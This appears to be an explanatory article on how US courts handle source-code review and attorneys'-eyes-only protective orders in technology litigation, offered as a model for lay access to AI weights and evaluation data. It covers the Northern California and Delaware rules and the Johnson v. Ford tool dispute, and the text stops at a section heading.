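# Source-code review rooms and attorneys'-eyes-only orders in technology litigation, and their use as a model for lay access to AI evidence

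## How courts let opponents see each other's secrets

In source-code review, one side in a lawsuit inspects the other side's confidential program text under restrictions that a court sets. American courts developed this procedure, along with orders that restrict sensitive documents to "attorneys' eyes only", because judges and juries often cannot decide a dispute over software without evidence that its owner would never willingly show a competitor. AI companies hold similar secrets: the model weights, which are the numbers (often hundreds of billions of them) that make up a trained model, and much of the evaluation data, meaning the questions, transcripts and scores from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. Letting ordinary citizens judge these systems requires deciding who may see this material and on what terms, and courts have made such decisions about software since at least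 the 1980s.

### Trade secrets and discovery

Most American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. Magistrate Judge Stormes (2012) quotes California's version in *Frank Brunckhorst Co., LLC v. Ihm et al*. Under that version, information is a trade secret if it derives economic value, actual or potential, from not being generally known to people who could profit from it, and if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. An owner who stops making those efforts therefore loses the legal protection.

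Source code, the program text that programmers write and read, usually meets both conditions. Customers normally receive a compiled version, which a computer can run but a person can barely read, while the source stays inside the company. Courts seldom have to decide whether source code qualifies. In *Brown Bag Software v. Symantec Corp* (Judge Tang, 1992), a case decided by the federal appeals court covering the western states, both sides agreed that the code was a trade secret.

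That dispute also shows why a lawsuit forces parties to disclose such material. In 1987 John Friend, an independent programmer, sold an outlining program called PC-Outline to Brown Bag Software and another, Grandview, to Symantec. Brown Bag sued Friend and Symantec, alleging that Grandview infringed its copyright in PC-Outline. Screens and menus can suggest copying, but the most direct evidence was in Grandview's source code, which Friend had kept in his custody.

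Brown Bag could ask for it through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets a broad scope for discovery. Since 2015 it has covered material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. Trade secrets don't get the exemption that protects a client's confidential talks with a lawyer. *The Attorneys Eyes Only Designation and Other Disclosure Restrictions*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, notes that without a court order, a litigant may use the documents it receives for any purpose, including direct competition with their owner.

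Courts let opponents see each other's secrets under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence exchanged in a lawsuit and what they may do with it. Under Rule 26(c), a judge who finds good cause may order that a trade secret not be disclosed, or that it be disclosed only in a specified way. The two sides usually negotiate the terms, and the judge signs them. WIPO's *An International Guide to Patent Case Management for Judges* lists the protective order among the first items of business in an American patent case. The order has to give litigators the product engineering and strategic plans they need, while keeping those documents from the public and from the people who make the opponent's competitive decisions.

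### The three tiers

The federal court for the Northern District of California, which includes Silicon Valley, has a much-used template called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. It sorts evidence into three tiers and covers disclosure by the producing party, which owns the secret, to the receiving party, which gets to inspect it.

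| Tier | What belongs in it | Who may see it on the receiving side |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Anything that qualifies for protection under Rule 26(c) | Outside lawyers, experts, and those officers, directors and employees (in-house lawyers among them) who need it for the case |
| Attorneys' eyes only (AEO) | Extremely sensitive material whose disclosure would create a substantial risk of serious harm that milder measures could not avoid | Outside lawyers and approved experts; optionally, a designated in-house lawyer with no part in competitive decision-making |
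| Source code | Code, comments and revision histories, and formulas or specifications that describe software or hardware in detail, where disclosure carries the same risk | Outside lawyers and approved experts |

The second tier excludes the receiving company itself, though the parties may agree to admit an in-house lawyer. The third tier, for source code, excludes that lawyer too. (WIPO's guide describes this tier as open to such in-house lawyers, but a note in the model order plainly excludes them.) At the third tier, the receiving party must also inspect the code in a secured room, on a computer with no internet or network connection, and gets paper copies of only limited portions.

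The producing party initially decides which tier applies and stamps the material before handing it over. It is tempted to stamp too much, so the model order bans mass or routine designations and provides a procedure for challenging any designation. The producing party bears the burden of persuasion in a challenge, but the stamp stays in effect until the judge rules.

The producing party also has a say in which experts may see its confidential material. The receiving party must send it the expert's name, CV and current employer, a list of everyone who has paid the expert for work in the field over the past five years, and the cases in which the expert has recently testified. Past and current employees of either side, or of a competitor, cannot serve. The producing party then has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, the producing party must prove that the risk of harm from disclosure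 outweighs the receiving party's need for it.

### Why the test turns on a person's role

The leading American case on who may see an opponent's secrets arose from a dispute over steel imports. U.S. Steel was contesting a finding by the International Trade Commission and wanted its in-house lawyers to see confidential information from foreign steel exporters. The trial judge refused, though he accepted that the lawyers were honest and took no part in competitive decisions. The papers filled several volumes and mixed secret facts with ordinary ones, and he thought no one could keep so much information separate from the rest of what they knew. He admitted that this was equally true of outside lawyers, but excluding them too would have made an adversarial proceeding impossible, so he excluded only the in-house lawyers.

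In *US Steel Corporation v. United States* (1984), Chief Judge Markey held for the majority of the Federal Circuit that a court cannot deny lawyers access to confidential information solely because they work in-house. It must look at each lawyer's actual activities and relationship with the client. He observed that some outside lawyers sit on their clients' boards, that law firms and clients often exchange staff, and that in-house lawyers answer to the same professional code and face the same sanctions as outside lawyers. The majority vacated the lower court's refusal and sent the question back, expressly without ordering access, though later judges sometimes cite the case as having let in-house lawyers in.

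The opinion's lasting contribution is a footnote defining "competitive decisionmaking", a phrase the parties had been using. Markey adopted it as shorthand for a lawyer's part in a client's decisions on matters such as pricing and product design, when the client makes those decisions in light of similar information about a competitor. A lawyer with that role may be denied access to the other side's secrets, however trustworthy the lawyer is.

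Brown Bag's case extended the test to software. Its outside lawyers had seen Symantec's attorneys'-eyes-only material but then withdrew, and a newly hired in-house lawyer took over. A magistrate barred him from viewing the documents directly. Brown Bag could instead hire an independent consultant to read them and advise on their relevance, and could ask the court to release individual items the consultant thought the lawyer needed. On appeal, Judge Tang set out a test that weighed the risk of secrets inadvertently reaching a competitor against the risk that protecting them would impair the other side's case. The court upheld the restriction because the lawyer worked for a small company and also handled marketing, contracts and employment. Had he seen the documents, he would have had to keep refusing his employer advice for fear of revealing Symantec's secrets.

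When courts stop in-house lawyers from seeing a rival's secrets, they are concerned more with what the lawyers will remember than with their character. A ruling from 2000 shows this most clearly. Intel was suing VIA Technologies, a rival chipset maker, and wanted one of its in-house litigators to see VIA's confidential papers. In *Intel Corp. v. Via Technologies, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Larson (2000) heard her testify and expressly credited her good faith and integrity, but still refused her access. She had estimated that two-thirds of Intel's intellectual-property suits ended in settlements that included a licence. She helped negotiate those licences, which meant weighing competitors' products against Intel's own, and she reported on them to the general managers of the business units concerned. If she had read VIA's files, she would have had to either withhold advice or give it while knowing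 VIA's secrets, and a promise to keep the documents locked up would not have solved that problem.

The inquiry can be very specific. In Stormes's case, between a distributor of Boar's Head delicatessen products and a former sub-distributor who had joined a competitor, the plaintiff's general counsel swore that he had no part in pricing, product development, marketing or sales. The judge accepted this and held that receiving emails about price changes did not make him a decision-maker. But she did not let him see the document in dispute, the competitor's distributor policy, because his declaration did not cover how the company managed its distributors.

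As Judge Nichols noted in his dissent in *U.S. Steel*, a test of this kind takes time and encourages each side to cast doubt on the other's lawyers. It is also applied less widely in practice than Markey's opinion might suggest. Under the Northern District's model order, outside lawyers can see AEO material without any inquiry into their role, while in-house lawyers must first tell the opponent about their present and foreseeable duties. Markey rejected in-house status as a sole ground for exclusion, but parties now agree to distinguish between in-house and outside lawyers by default. One optional clause does apply a role test to everyone, barring anyone who sees the restricted material from drafting or amending patents on the same subject until two years after the case ends.

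Companies with secrets to protect seem to prefer the default, which gives access to an opponent's outside lawyers but not its in-house ones. When the U.S. government sued in 2004 to stop Oracle from buying its rival PeopleSoft, the trial judge allowed two Oracle in-house lawyers to read other companies' most confidential papers. He found that neither took part in competitive decisions and that Oracle, facing trial within four months of the complaint, needed their specialised knowledge. According to the court record, ten outside companies had asked him to keep in-house lawyers away from their documents, but none had objected to Oracle's outside lawyers. In its appeal brief in *United States of America v. Oracle Corporation*, the U.S. Department of Justice argued that companies would cooperate less with future investigations if they merely believed such access was dangerous. It did not question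 the two lawyers' ethics. The department was defending its own supply of evidence, so its prediction deserves some discount.

### The client who cannot see the evidence

Under an AEO order, a company that pays for and directs a lawsuit, and must live with the result, may not see some of the evidence that decides it. Brown Bag argued that this denied it due process because the order interfered with its choice of lawyer and might have hidden facts it needed to oppose summary judgment (a ruling without trial). In the Boar's Head case, the general counsel was responsible for recommending whether to settle, which the outside lawyers had no authority to do. He said he could not judge a settlement offer or calculate damages without reading the restricted papers. Lawyers must inform and advise their client, but they must also obey the court's order, and FBT Gibbons finds little legal authority on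 what to do when these duties conflict.

Courts answer that the client can act through outside lawyers and experts, who read the material and give advice without revealing what they read. A party that wants more access must show that the restriction harms its ability to present its case, not just that it makes its lawyers harder to manage. Intel's litigator conceded that a similar restriction in a parallel proceeding had made her work "difficult" but had not impaired the case. Stormes thought the Boar's Head general counsel could still make a recommendation after conferring with outside lawyers. Brown Bag had never tried using the consultant that the magistrate offered it.

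This answer is fair for a company like Intel, whose outside firm advertised more than 230 intellectual-property lawyers, but weaker for a small litigant. It assumes the excluded party can afford a capable intermediary, and it requires that party to prove what it lost by not seeing documents it has not seen. Making the request item by item through a consultant eases the second problem, because the consultant knows what is there, but it doesn't help a party that can't afford a capable consultant.

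European law gives more weight to the objection. Article 9 of the EU Trade Secrets Directive, adopted in 2016, also lets courts restrict documents and hearings to a limited circle of people. But the circle must include "at least, one natural person from each party" as well as the parties' lawyers or other representatives, so a court cannot confine the evidence to lawyers. That person must keep the secret, and a company may propose who it should be, subject to the court's control. The guarantee covers lawsuits over the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of trade secrets, so it doesn't cover a copyright or patent case over software unless national law extends the rule. Where it applies, the European legislature has accepted a risk that the courts in the American cases treated as a reason for exclusion.

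### Protective orders and sealing

A protective order governs the material that parties exchange, most of which never reaches a judge. Different rules apply once a party files a document with the court, because the public has a long-standing right to inspect court records and see what a decision rests on. Keeping a filing or exhibit from the public is called sealing, and it requires a separate, stronger justification. In the Northern District of California's *Model Stipulated Protective Order* for ordinary cases, the parties acknowledge that their agreement does not entitle them to file anything under seal. They need a further order covering the specific material. In the western federal courts, good cause is enough for a protective order, but a party must show "compelling reasons" to seal papers that bear closely on the merits.

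Both of the Northern District's model orders leave the use of protected material at trial to a separate agreement or order, and information that enters the public record through trial loses its protection. A company that has kept its code secret through two years of discovery may therefore have to fight for that secrecy again just before a jury hears the evidence, in some cases by asking the judge to close the courtroom.

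### Reviewers and jurors

In these cases, reviewers are lawyers or experts who search the secret material directly, under the order's restrictions. They can follow a suspicion from one file to the next, but they have no vote on the verdict. Jurors see only selected parts of the material and cannot search for more, so their verdict depends on what the reviewers found, what the lawyers chose to show and how well a witness explained it.

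In ordinary litigation the reviewers work for one side, and the other side's experts answer them. In his *U.S. Steel* dissent, Nichols suggested that an expert acceptable to both parties could instead examine the documents and report to the court without revealing business secrets. This would have avoided the argument over which lawyers to trust, but the judge would have had to rely on one person's reading, with no opponent in a position to contest it. Nichols himself called the advocacy of opposing lawyers a great benefit, though one the court could do without if necessary.

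The Northern District's lists of permitted viewers include mock jurors, members of the public whom lawyers hire to rehearse a case before trial. The order for ordinary cases lets them see confidential material once they have signed an undertaking. A note in the patent version suggests that the parties may wish to let them see even the higher tiers, using a simplified form drafted for the purpose. Neither list mentions actual jurors, whose access falls under the separate arrangements for trial.

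## The Northern California and Delaware rules for reviewing source code

Two federal courts that hear many technology disputes, the Northern District of California and the District of Delaware, publish their own terms for source-code review. The Northern California order leaves the code with the producing party's lawyers and sets detailed rules for the reviewer. Delaware's much shorter standard places the code with a neutral third party and gives the reviewer ways to check whether anything is missing or altered.

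Suppose that a company with software patents sues a rival in San Francisco and hires a computer scientist to read the rival's code.

### How the code reaches the review room

The Northern District of California's *Patent Local Rules* require the patent holder to first serve a chart identifying where it believes each element of its patent claims appears in the rival's product. The rival then has 45 days to respond and to hand over, or open for inspection, source code or other documents sufficient to show how the accused parts of the product work. It cannot refuse on grounds of secrecy unless a judge agrees. The patent holder therefore needs a theory of the case before its expert sees any code. If the expert then finds something unexpected, the patent holder can amend its chart only with the court's permission, though the rules list the recent discovery of non-public information among the good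 reasons for granting it.

The rules also put a protective order in place from the start. The terms of this default order, the *Patent Local Rule 2-2 Interim Model Protective Order*, govern until a judge enters different ones. According to WIPO's guide for judges, default orders let discovery begin promptly. They also encourage the parties to agree, since both sides know what the court will otherwise impose.

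No rule requires the template outside patent cases, but judges rely on it heavily. In *Doe v. Kaiser Found. Health Plan*, Magistrate Judge Kang (2023) applied it to a suit by patients who alleged that Kaiser's website let technology companies intercept their medical information. The patients wanted the court's less strict order for ordinary cases, because they held no patents and did not compete with Kaiser. Kang chose the stricter one, especially because they were asking for source code. He treated its terms as "presumptively reasonable", so a party that wants to change them must show specific harm or prejudice. The patients failed to show this for nearly every change they proposed.

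One of those changes would have let the receiving party itself, not just its lawyers and experts, see AEO material and code. Kang thought it made no sense to give an entire party access to its opponent's most confidential information. But the patients had apparently not meant to ask for that, and they did not argue that a refusal would harm them. His ruling is therefore weak evidence of how a judge would treat a well-argued request from a lay litigant who could not use the information commercially.

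### Vetting the expert

Before the expert can see anything at the two higher tiers, the receiving party must send the producing party her résumé and her recent record of employers, paid work and testimony. Under the Northern District of California's model order, the request must also state which categories of secret material she would see. The record covers every client she has served professionally in the past five years, including those whose work did not involve lawsuits.

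The disclosures about experts protect the producing party against an expert with undisclosed ties. The patients in the Kaiser case wanted to limit them to experts who worked for a competitor or expected to. Kang answered that technical experts also consult for companies, start their own, and help clients build patent portfolios, and that these relationships are often not public. The check has to come before access because an expert can't unlearn what she has read. Kang also noted that experts, unlike lawyers, generally don't face professional discipline for misusing a secret.

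An undertaking partly fills that gap. In it, the expert declares under penalty of perjury that she has read and understood the order. She agrees to obey it, acknowledges that a breach could put her in contempt of court, and accepts the court's authority over her even after the case ends.

To get access, the receiving party has to reveal whom it is consulting. The patients called this an unfair advantage for Kaiser. Kang replied that a party controls the timing, since the duty arises only when it wants to show an expert secret material, and that the other side would learn the same facts later anyway. That holds for experts who will testify, but it is less convincing for background consultants, who are vetted in the same way under the order and whose names an opponent might otherwise never learn. A footnote in the order suggests that, for AEO material but not for source code, the parties could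 agree to keep experts' identities secret as long as no expert works for a competitor or expects to. That would protect the receiving party's strategy but remove most of the vetting.

Kang also refused to relax the exclusion of past employees, who may know the most about the system, noting that more than two million people in the American workforce hold computing degrees. Eligible experts may be harder to find in a specialised field, where many of the people who understand a system may have worked for its maker or a rival.

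If the producing party doesn't object within 14 days, the expert can start. If it objects, the two sides must discuss the matter by voice within seven days. If they still disagree, the receiving party must file a motion explaining why the expert needs the material and suggesting further precautions. The receiving party therefore bears the trouble and delay of going to court, but the producing party carries the burden of proof, so a judge who is left in doubt should rule for the receiving party.

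A producing party can meet this burden even against an academic. Artists suing Stability AI and other companies over AI image generators wanted the computer scientist Ben Zhao to read AEO and source-code material. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025) upheld the companies' objection. Zhao had released tools meant to disrupt their products, and the magistrate judge treated him much as she would a competitor. District Judge Orrick (2025), in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, left the ruling in place. He held that it did not misapply the law, even if it expanded the idea of a competitor. Zhao could still testify and help the artists in other ways, and Orrick let them propose a new schedule if they needed another expert. The work that led the court to deny Zhao access may also have been part of what made him useful to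 the artists.

### The secured room

Once cleared, the expert reviews the code during business hours at an office of the producing party's lawyers or another place that both sides accept. The code is on a standalone computer in a secured room, and she may not copy any of it onto a disk or device. Courts have not always been this strict. K&L Gates' *Collaboration Props., Inc. v. Tandberg ASA* (2006) describes an order from the same district under which the patent holder's lawyers or expert would keep an electronic copy of the code, using the expert's security arrangements, and could make no more than three paper copies. That order put much more trust in the receiving party and let an expert work in her own office, with her own software and at any hour.

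Working on the opponent's premises can be expensive. When the two sides are far apart, the Northern District of California suggests instead a location reasonably convenient for the receiving party and its experts. Kaiser wanted to confine inspection to its lawyers' offices in Northern California, and the patients wanted the code sent somewhere convenient for them. Kang told the lawyers to cooperate. If they could not, the patients' lawyers could choose any American office of Kaiser's law firm, with 30 days' notice. This let Kaiser's lawyers keep the code but stopped them from using distance to discourage inspection.

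The producing party must supply the code in a format that the expert can reasonably review and search in the room, so it cannot simply give her thousands of pages of unsearchable images. But the order does not list required software or set rules for taking notes, and litigants in Johnson v. Ford and Sectra v. Cisco fought over such details.

The producing party may watch the expert at work, but only to ensure that she does not record, copy or transmit code without permission. This limit protects the receiving party, because the files an expert opens, and their order, can reveal what she suspects. The limit is hard to enforce. Someone sitting close enough to spot copying may also see which files are on the screen, and the expert cannot tell what that person later reports to colleagues.

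### Paper copies and records

When the expert finds an important passage, her side can ask for it on paper. The Northern District of California allows paper copies only of limited portions that are reasonably necessary for court filings, expert reports, depositions, trial or similar purposes. She cannot request printouts in order to read the code for the first time at home. These limits prevent the receiving party from rebuilding the program page by page outside the room.

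The producing party prints, numbers and stamps the pages, and it may object that the request is too large. If it does, the receiving party must file the motion and persuade the judge, a burden that falls on the producing party in a dispute over a confidentiality label. The court declined to change this allocation in *EPL Holdings v. Apple* (2013), according to K&L Gates' summary, *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. The allocation matters because the expert has to justify her pages when she may not yet know which ones will be decisive, and because she reveals what she thinks of a passage when she explains to the opponent why she needs it.

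The receiving party must keep printed code in a locked area and record everyone who has inspected any part of the code. An optional log gives the dates and times of each visit. If lawyers use printed code at a deposition, the producing party collects it at the end of the day, and nobody may leave it with the court reporter. The inspection records would help trace a leak, such as the leak of licence terms in Apple v. Samsung, but they cannot show what a reader remembers or tells someone else.

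The receiving party also may not scan the paper or convert anything on it into electronic form. Read literally, this would stop an expert from typing any code into her report, although other parts of the order plainly allow for code in reports. It would also seem to keep printed code out of AI tools. The template has no such barrier at the lower tiers, and in May 2026 a judge in Litton v. Roblox, a group of 28 related cases alleging harm from video games, refused to add one. EDRM's *Unicorn Rejects A.I. Protective Confidentiality Order* (2026) argues that the court applied its model order too strictly. The dispute shows that the presumption in favour of the template can also defeat a request for more secrecy.

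The receiving party must return or destroy the protected material within 60 days of the end of the case, including appeals, and certify in writing that it has done so. Its lawyers may keep an archive of filings, exhibits, expert reports and working papers, even if these contain protected material, but the order still applies to that material.

### The two-year bar on patent work

An expert can lose future clients because of the order's optional ban on patent work. The ban forbids her to draft or amend patent claims or to advise on their scope, though she may still help someone challenge a patent before the Patent Office.

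The ban deals with a risk that arises because an applicant can rewrite the claims in a pending patent application. Someone who has read a competitor's unreleased design could word the new claims to cover it, and the competitor would then infringe a patent that its own evidence had helped to shape. A promise of confidentiality does not remove this risk, because the person writing the claims could use the secret without revealing it to anyone, and might not even be aware of doing so.

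In 2010 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, decided when judges may impose such a ban. Island Intellectual Property had sued Deutsche Bank over three patents on deposit-sweep services, which automatically move customers' money between accounts. Island also had 19 related applications pending, at least 15 of them unpublished. Deutsche Bank asked the court to ban anyone who read its technical secrets from doing patent work. A magistrate judge imposed the ban on Island's trial lawyers but exempted their lead lawyer, Charles Macedo, and the district judge upheld the exemption.

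Circuit Judge Linn (2010), in *In re Deutsche Bank*, began with an earlier court's observation that people find it very hard to "compartmentalize and selectively suppress information once learned", however good their intentions. Trial judges had disagreed about whether patent work always counts as competitive decision-making. Linn applied Markey's approach from *U.S. Steel* and held that it depends on what the particular lawyer does. A lawyer who only files drawings or passes on letters from the Patent Office poses little risk, while one who decides what an application should claim, or which parts of a claim to give up, poses far more. Harder cases fall in between, such as a junior lawyer who mostly follows instructions but sometimes shapes an application.

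Linn held that a party seeking a ban must show that the information triggering it, the work it forbids, its duration and its subject all reasonably reflect the risk. Financial data would not normally justify a ban, but details of a new technology might. A party that wants to exempt one of its lawyers must show that the lawyer's patent work is unlikely to involve competitive decisions on the subject of the lawsuit, and that losing its choice of lawyer would harm it more than inadvertent use of the information would harm its opponent. The lower court did not appear to have a full record of Macedo's patent work, so the Federal Circuit sent the question back.

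The ban favours the producing party and is hardest on a small company that relies on the same lawyer for its patents and its lawsuits. Linn recognised that the experience that makes a lawyer valuable to a client often creates the risk. His opinion concerns lawyers, but the model clause covers any individual who sees the material, so an expert who earns part of her living advising on patents may decline the case.

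### Checks on the producing party

Most of the restrictions described so far apply to the reviewer, but the Northern District of California also limits how the producing party labels documents. It bans mass labelling and requires the party to label only the parts of a document that qualify, where practical, and to withdraw any label it realises was a mistake. A label that is clearly unjustified, or meant to slow the case down or raise the opponent's costs, can lead to sanctions, although according to WIPO's guide these are likely only in extreme cases.

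The stronger check is automatic waiver, under which a challenged label lapses, without a ruling on whether it was justified, if the producing party does not ask the court in time to keep it. The challenger first identifies each disputed label in writing and explains what is wrong with it, and the two sides must begin discussing it by voice within 14 days. If they cannot agree, the producing party must go to the court within 21 days of the first notice or within 14 days of the parties agreeing that talks have failed, whichever comes first.

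Under these rules, defending a doubtful confidentiality label takes more work than challenging one. In *California Parents for the Equalization of Educational Materials v. Torlakson*, a Northern District of California case, the plaintiffs challenged the confidentiality of 67 documents about a faculty group's review of a state education framework, and a professor named Kenoyer had to file a motion to keep them confidential. The duty to file can thus fall on an individual as well as on a large company with a legal department. Because a challenger could abuse the procedure by contesting thousands of labels at once, the model order lets the parties agree that the challenger must file the motion after a certain number of challenges, though the producing party would still have to persuade the judge.

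The checks probably do little to open up source code itself, since code that a company has kept private will nearly always qualify for the label. They matter more for the related specifications, test reports and emails. As worded, the Northern District of California's order also allows a "Non-Party" to challenge a label, a term it defines to include any person or organisation outside the lawsuit. This could include a journalist or an interested citizen, but they would have to know that a document existed and have some reason to think the label was wrong.

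### Delaware's default standard

The District of Delaware's *Default Standard for Access to Source Code* applies when the parties cannot agree on their own terms. It has eight short paragraphs and dates from December 2011. The court still publishes it unchanged alongside the local rules that took effect in September 2026 (District of Delaware, 2026).

| | Northern District of California | Delaware |
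|---|---|---|
| Where the computer is | Office of the producing party's lawyers, or another agreed place | With an independent escrow agent, whose fees the parties share |
| Who may inspect | Outside lawyers and approved experts, with no fixed limit on numbers | Two outside lawyers and two experts, all approved |
| The producing party's role during review | May watch, but only to prevent copying | Has no further access to the computer during discovery |
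| Paper copies | Limited portions that are reasonably necessary | None without the producing party's consent or a court order |
| Software | Code must be reasonably searchable | Tools to view, search, number lines, compare files and compute checksums |
| Checking for gaps | No specific provision | File list with checksums, and build tools if the court finds them necessary |

An escrow agent is a third party who holds the computer for both sides. If the sides cannot agree on an agent, each proposes candidates and the court chooses. This protects the receiving party, because the producing party cannot change files after the review has started or examine the machine for traces of what the expert searched for. But sharing the fees is harder on a small litigant, and the limits on people and printing favour the producing party more than the Californian terms do. With only two experts, a party may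 struggle to cover a program that combines several specialised technologies.

Delaware's rules do more than Northern California's to help a reviewer confirm that she has the right files. The producing party must list the name, location and MD5 checksum of every source file and executable file (a program in the form that a computer runs). An MD5 checksum is a string of 32 characters that a standard formula computes from a file's contents. Changing even one letter in the file will almost certainly change the string. The reviewer can run the formula on the review computer, and if her result differs from the one on the printed list, the file is not the one that the producing party listed.

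A matching checksum shows that the file has not changed since the producing party made the list, but not that the party listed the code it used in its product. Cryptographers have also known since 2004 how to construct two different files with the same MD5 checksum. MD5 still works well for detecting accidental changes and ordinary later edits. It gives less protection against a producing party that planned to deceive from the beginning, though such a party could more simply leave a file off the list.

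The required software helps to find omissions of that kind. The expert can search for text across many files, which may show that the program calls a missing component. She can also compare two files line by line to see what changed between versions, or how closely one program resembles another. Line numbers let her cite a passage precisely enough for the opposing expert to find and dispute it.

The producing party must supply the tools and instructions for rebuilding the application only if the court decides that missing files are a real concern, so the receiving party first needs enough evidence to convince a judge that something may be missing. The tools include compilers and build scripts, which turn source code into a working program. If the build stops because a file is absent, the expert has direct evidence of a gap. A successful build is good evidence that the code is complete, and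 the expert can compare the result with the product that customers receive. The two may not match exactly even if the source is genuine, because compilers often insert details such as the date.

Delaware's rules are short and leave the parties much to argue about. In a patent suit over satellite radio, *Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft Zur Forderung der angewandten Forschung e.V. v. Sirius XM Radio Inc*, Magistrate Judge Fallon (2017) added terms to avoid revisiting the subject. She required seven days' notice of who would attend, a signed log and a limit of 500 printed pages without further agreement. She also banned recording devices from the room but required a private space at the site where visitors could use their electronics. Her definition of source code covered both software and the files that engineers use to design chips, because a competitor could use those files to copy the hardware.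 These additions made the restrictions on the reviewer much like those in California.

### Mock jurors and the trial

Neither court wrote its template for lay readers, but a footnote in the Northern District of California's comes close to providing for them. It lets the parties give mock jurors access to the two higher tiers if the jurors sign a simplified undertaking. The vetting procedure for experts does not extend to mock jurors, so they would not have to supply a résumé or list their past employers, and the producing party would not get 14 days to object to each one. Both sides may accept this because each wants to rehearse its case, and because a mock juror would normally see a short presentation by lawyers instead of searching the code.

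The suggestion has no effect unless the parties adopt it, and many do not. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Preventing Your Agreed Protective Order from Interfering with Jury Research* warns that agreed orders often define the permitted viewers too narrowly to include mock jurors, even ones willing to sign. Some orders arguably exclude the jury consultant as well. The footnote is therefore evidence that a court considers lay access to highly confidential material acceptable when both sides consent, but not that a producing party would consent when only its opponent stood to benefit.

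The template leaves the rules for real jurors to the separate arrangements for trial. Under one Northern District of California judge's *Standing Order re Discovery Disputes, Protective Orders, and ESI Orders*, any document that a party offers as a trial exhibit loses its confidential status, whatever the protective order provides, unless someone shows the "most compelling" reasons for keeping it. A party that wants to keep a document or a witness's testimony confidential during the trial must ask in advance.

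## Notes, printouts and software tools in Johnson v. Ford and Sectra v. Cisco

An expert's progress in the review room depends on what software she can run, what she can write down and how many printed pages she can take away. The standard room rules leave much of this to the parties. In Johnson v. Ford, a suit over cars that allegedly accelerated on their own, the parties could not agree, so a magistrate judge heard two software engineers explain under oath how they examine code. Eleven years later, in Sectra v. Cisco, a judge had to decide whether a patent holder could use an AI model for some of the code review.

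### What each side wanted from Ford's code

The plaintiffs in Johnson v. Ford drove Ford vehicles built between 2002 and 2010. They alleged that the electronic throttle control could open the throttle without any action by the driver, because Ford had not designed it to handle faults such as electromagnetic interference, short circuits and fluctuating voltage. Ford asked the court to deny them any access to the source code. The court refused in April 2015 and told the two sides to negotiate a special protective order. They could not agree, so Magistrate Judge Eifert (2015) had to settle their main disagreement in *Belville et al v. Ford Motor Company*, the docket title of the same litigation.

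The drivers wanted "write access", a copy of the code their experts could edit. Ford offered a read-only copy and opposed adding compilers, simulators or other tools. It told the court that even its suppliers had only ever viewed this code in a Ford building, on a Ford computer operated by a Ford employee.

Ford argued that an expert could edit the code without leaving a trace, and that the edited version would no longer represent the software in the cars. It also feared that an editable copy would help a wrongdoer build a counterfeit throttle program. The drivers replied that they could not learn how the parts of the program interacted just by reading it, and that they needed to feed it faults and see how it responded. They added that a file-comparison tool would reveal any change they made.

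### Two engineers on how to examine a million lines

At a hearing in May 2015, the drivers' expert, Nigel Jones, demonstrated a code review for the judge in an integrated development environment, a program that combines an editor with tools for searching, compiling and debugging. Jones testified that a skilled engineer can read and understand only 100 lines of code a day, and that Ford's code presumably ran to about a million. At that rate, one engineer would need 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. Nobody proposed to read all of it line by line, so the expert's tools would largely determine which parts the expert examined closely.

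Jones explained that a compiler issues warnings about possible errors as it turns source code into a working program. He wanted the same compiler that Ford used, since compilers differ. A debugger helps an engineer find errors while the program runs. Jones would use one to check timing, memory use, and "race conditions", in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

The most contested technique was fault injection. Jones altered the code to force it to accept values he had chosen, then ran it in a simulator to see the output. He conceded that the altered program was not the one in Ford's cars. When Eifert asked whether such values could occur in practice, Jones answered that a frayed wire, a loose connection or interference from a mobile-phone tower could produce almost any signal. He could test some hypotheses by reasoning alone, but others were too complicated,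 and some faults were very hard to create in physical hardware.

Ford's expert, John Kelly, agreed that the drivers should look for conditions that made the software fail, but he would have tested the finished product. An engineer could read the code, form a hypothesis, and then apply voltages to the pins of the real control module to see whether the failure occurred. He thought changing the code was unnecessary and would create confusion, because a complex system might have thousands of files, and after enough edits it would be nearly impossible to tell which versions were in the program being tested.

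Some of the disagreement came from confusion over what "read-only" meant. Jones said that he could not run a debugger on read-only code because a debugger has to create files. Kelly said that he could. After the hearing, the drivers submitted a list of about 50 tools that largely explained the disagreement. Nearly all of the tools needed permission to save files on the computer's disk, but not to alter the source code. A review computer can let tools save files without letting them change the source code.

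### Eifert's ruling

Eifert ordered read-only access. She accepted that the drivers' experts did not need to edit anything to do most of what Jones had demonstrated, and that an edited program would not represent the one in the drivers' vehicles. She found that any further benefit did not outweigh Ford's security concerns "at this juncture". She also thought it premature to grant write access to people who had not yet looked at the code.

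Her point about representativeness is stronger than her point about security, because an edited copy in a locked room is no easier to steal than a read-only one. Ford could also have addressed its worry about untraceable edits fairly simply, by keeping an untouched reference copy and comparing checksums, as Delaware's rules allow. But the drivers had not shown that they needed to edit the code to find a defect, and her wording let them ask again after reading the code.

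She was far less receptive to Ford's objections to particular tools. Ford had accepted six tools or types of tool from a list of roughly 50. It objected to others because they were duplicates or because its own engineers did not use them. Eifert cited NASA engineers who had examined Toyota's code in an earlier investigation of unintended acceleration. They had found that no single technique reliably catches every weakness, and that different analysis programs produce warnings that overlap very little. A second tool of the same kind may therefore find what the first missed, and a tool the manufacturer never used may be especially valuable.

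The drivers' experts could use every listed tool that worked with read-only code, as long as repeated testing did not delay the case unnecessarily. They could also use a compiler similar to Ford's. They had to give Ford ten business days' notice of any new tool, and if Ford objected, they had to wait for an agreement or a ruling.

The drivers proposed keeping the code on a server at Ford and letting their experts reach it over an encrypted connection, from computers with fingerprint or retina scanners. They considered the added risk of hacking too small to justify the cost of sending experts to a Ford site. Eifert preferred a secure room with no outside electronic devices, and no copies unless both sides agreed. She left the parties to decide whether experts could take notes and where they would write their reports.

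She also told the drivers to have their experts start with the code for the 2005 Explorer and the 2005 Mustang. The drivers' lawyer had reported that tests on those two models had reproduced sudden acceleration. The experts were then to estimate how long the rest of the code would take. Ford had different versions of the code for each model line and possibly for each engine, so starting with two models spared both sides from searching all of it at once.

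### Limits on notes and printouts

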